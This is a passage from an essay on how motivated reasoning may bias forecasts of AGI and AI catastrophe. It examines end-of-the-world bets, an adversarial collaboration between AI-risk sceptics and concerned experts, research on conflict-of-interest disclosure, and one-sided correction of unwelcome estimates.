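Caplan thought of it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that figure. Consider a pessimist who could safely earn 2% a year above inflation. His $100 would be worth about $129 in 2030, so promising to repay $200 makes sense only if he thinks the chance of a catastrophe by then, which would spare him from paying, is above about 35%. He would also need to spend the money while he could still enjoy it.

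But an ordinary loan offers the same benefit. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments what made the bet different, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage either if the world ended. A pessimist who can borrow at 4% above inflation should do that instead of taking Caplan's terms, however likely he thinks catastrophe is. So refusing the bet is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe his own warnings. Caplan has replied, in effect, that he has never met a pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy his last years. But most people would hesitate to do that even if they thought catastrophe was 50% likely, because they would also have a 50% chance of living with the debt.

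Accepting the bet isn't strong evidence of belief either. Yudkowsky explained that he had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars, on a Go match and the 2016 election, while Caplan kept winning his. He wanted to exploit Caplan's luck by having him bet on the world's survival, and stressed that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about the date. He very much hopes to lose, because he wins only if the world ends.

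*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a later bet with the same 2030 deadline but a higher price for the pessimist. Caplan paid a second pessimist $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation. Doubling the money in under four years implies a real interest rate of at least 19% a year. If safe investments return 2%, the pessimist would expect to profit only if they put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above about 46%.

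Someone else used the same design for a larger bet with Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was at most five years away and would carry a 90% chance of doom. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes the bet, in which €10,000 was paid in advance, on whether humanity would survive to the end of 2027. The sceptic, who put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million, wanted to raise money for animal welfare. Both men staked enough money that losing it would hurt, but their estimates remained very far apart.

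Bets on the economy avoid most of these problems, because the winner can expect to be alive to collect. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's $5,000 bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy by the end of 2044. Karnofsky can win whether the change is very good or very bad. This separates how soon AI will matter from whether people should welcome it, which is useful when someone's hopes might be influencing both answers. Money doesn't reliably remove wishful thinking, so bets probably help more by making people state exactly what they expect and by leaving a record.

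### Making opponents work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study or investigate a question together. If motivated cognition persists because people can avoid good opposing arguments, weeks of working with well-informed opponents should weaken it.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

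| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's probability of catastrophe was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 167 times at the end. Many participants said their forecasts changed for reasons unrelated to the project's arguments. One of the best questions they found was whether testers such as METR would discover dangerous abilities in AI systems. Both sides agreed in advance that the answer was important, but learning it in 2030 should close only about 5% of the gap between them.

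The sceptics and the concerned participants did learn where they disagreed. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. They agreed that powerful AI was very likely this century, and disagreed much more about what would happen afterwards. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

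The Forecasting Research Institute mentions motivated cognition as one possible reason why so much discussion changed participants' views so little. One reader argued that the concerned participants had more at stake, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2 or 3%. But the project didn't measure anyone's stakes, and people with different starting assumptions can keep disagreeing without any motive to do so. The organisers also found the concerned participants through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the wider effective altruist community, so selection could explain why they shared a view.

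Adversarial collaborations in other fields rarely convert participants to the opposing view either. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". No one who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so these figures probably overstate how well the method works.

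Most of the scholars did think the joint work was better than their usual research, because they had to justify choices that their own side would have let pass. For AI timelines, this scrutiny may be the more realistic benefit. Two forecasters with opposite hopes could agree on a definition of AGI, choose the data together and write down what each result would imply before seeing it. They might still end up with different dates, but neither could quietly choose the data that suited her.

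### Disclosing a stake

If people can't remove their bias, they can at least disclose its possible causes. A forecaster could publish her forecast along with her employer, her shareholdings, the date she would prefer, and perhaps her age or whether she has a cryonics contract. Readers could then decide how much to discount the forecast.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in 2005 that disclosing a conflict of interest can make its effects worse. They had people estimate the value of coins in a jar seen only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had a closer look. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, others when it was high. Among advisers paid for high estimates, those who had to disclose this gave suggestions about a fifth higher than those whose incentive stayed secret. The estimators discounted the disclosed advice, but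 too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were less accurate than without disclosure.

The researchers suggested that advisers feel freer to push their own interests once they have warned the listener, an effect known as moral licensing. Advisers may also exaggerate because they expect the listener to give their advice less weight. An employee of an AI company who has mentioned her shares might likewise feel that any further caution is the reader's responsibility.

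Listeners have trouble using a disclosure even when it doesn't change the advice. In a trial at a medical journal, Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues gave some reviewers but not others the authors' conflict-of-interest statements. Across almost 1,500 papers, the ratings averaged about 2.7 out of 5 in both groups. The reviewers may have judged each paper on its merits, or they may not have known how much to discount it. Someone who learns that a forecaster owns shares in Anthropic has no way to know whether to add two years to her predicted date or ten.

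Disclosure can also put pressure on listeners. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. This pressure is less of a concern for a published forecast than for a conversation between colleagues, though in a close community published forecasts often come up in such conversations.

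Later results on disclosure were more encouraging for advisers who can give up their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who had to disclose conflicts were more likely to avoid them. Sah found in 2019 that disclosure could reduce bias when it reminded advisers of a duty to put their clients first. An AI researcher who dislikes having to mention her shares could sell them or pledge them to charity. But she can't give up her wish to survive, and slightly better forecasts wouldn't justify publishing a list of forecasters' illnesses.

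### Correcting only unwelcome conclusions

All these methods leave people free to choose when to use them, and a motivated forecaster tends to suspect bias in the conclusions she dislikes. Suppose she wants AGI early and is equally likely to reach an honest estimate of 2035 or 2055. She accepts 2035, but if she gets 2055, she worries that she has been too cautious, considers the opposite and moves to 2050. Each step looks reasonable, but her average estimate falls from 2045 to mid-2042. It would have stayed at 2045 if she had also questioned 2035 and moved it to 2040.

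Correcting for real biases can make a forecast less accurate if other biases were offsetting them. Suppose hope makes a forecaster's predicted date three years too early, her friends' opinions make it another two years too early, and fear of ridicule makes it four years too late. Her prediction is then one year too early. If she corrects only for hope and her friends' influence, it will be four years too late.

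People can also overcorrect. The forum user who blamed a wish for significance adjusted far more than was needed to remove its effect. People who know that a bias exists know which way to adjust but not by how much, so they can stop wherever they like.

The best safeguard is to choose a correction method before seeing how it changes the estimate. A forecaster could decide to consider the opposite for every estimate, or toss a coin to choose which ones to check. She could also ask a colleague who hopes for the opposite answer to review her corrections. If she can't say how large a bias is, she could widen her range of dates instead of shifting it.

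The tournament researchers tested their training in randomised trials and judged it by whether it made forecasts more accurate, so a method that merely pushed people towards a favourite answer would usually have failed. No one can yet score forecasts of AGI's arrival for accuracy. But a forecaster can publish her estimate before and after each correction, so readers can see whether every correction over several years has moved her date earlier.
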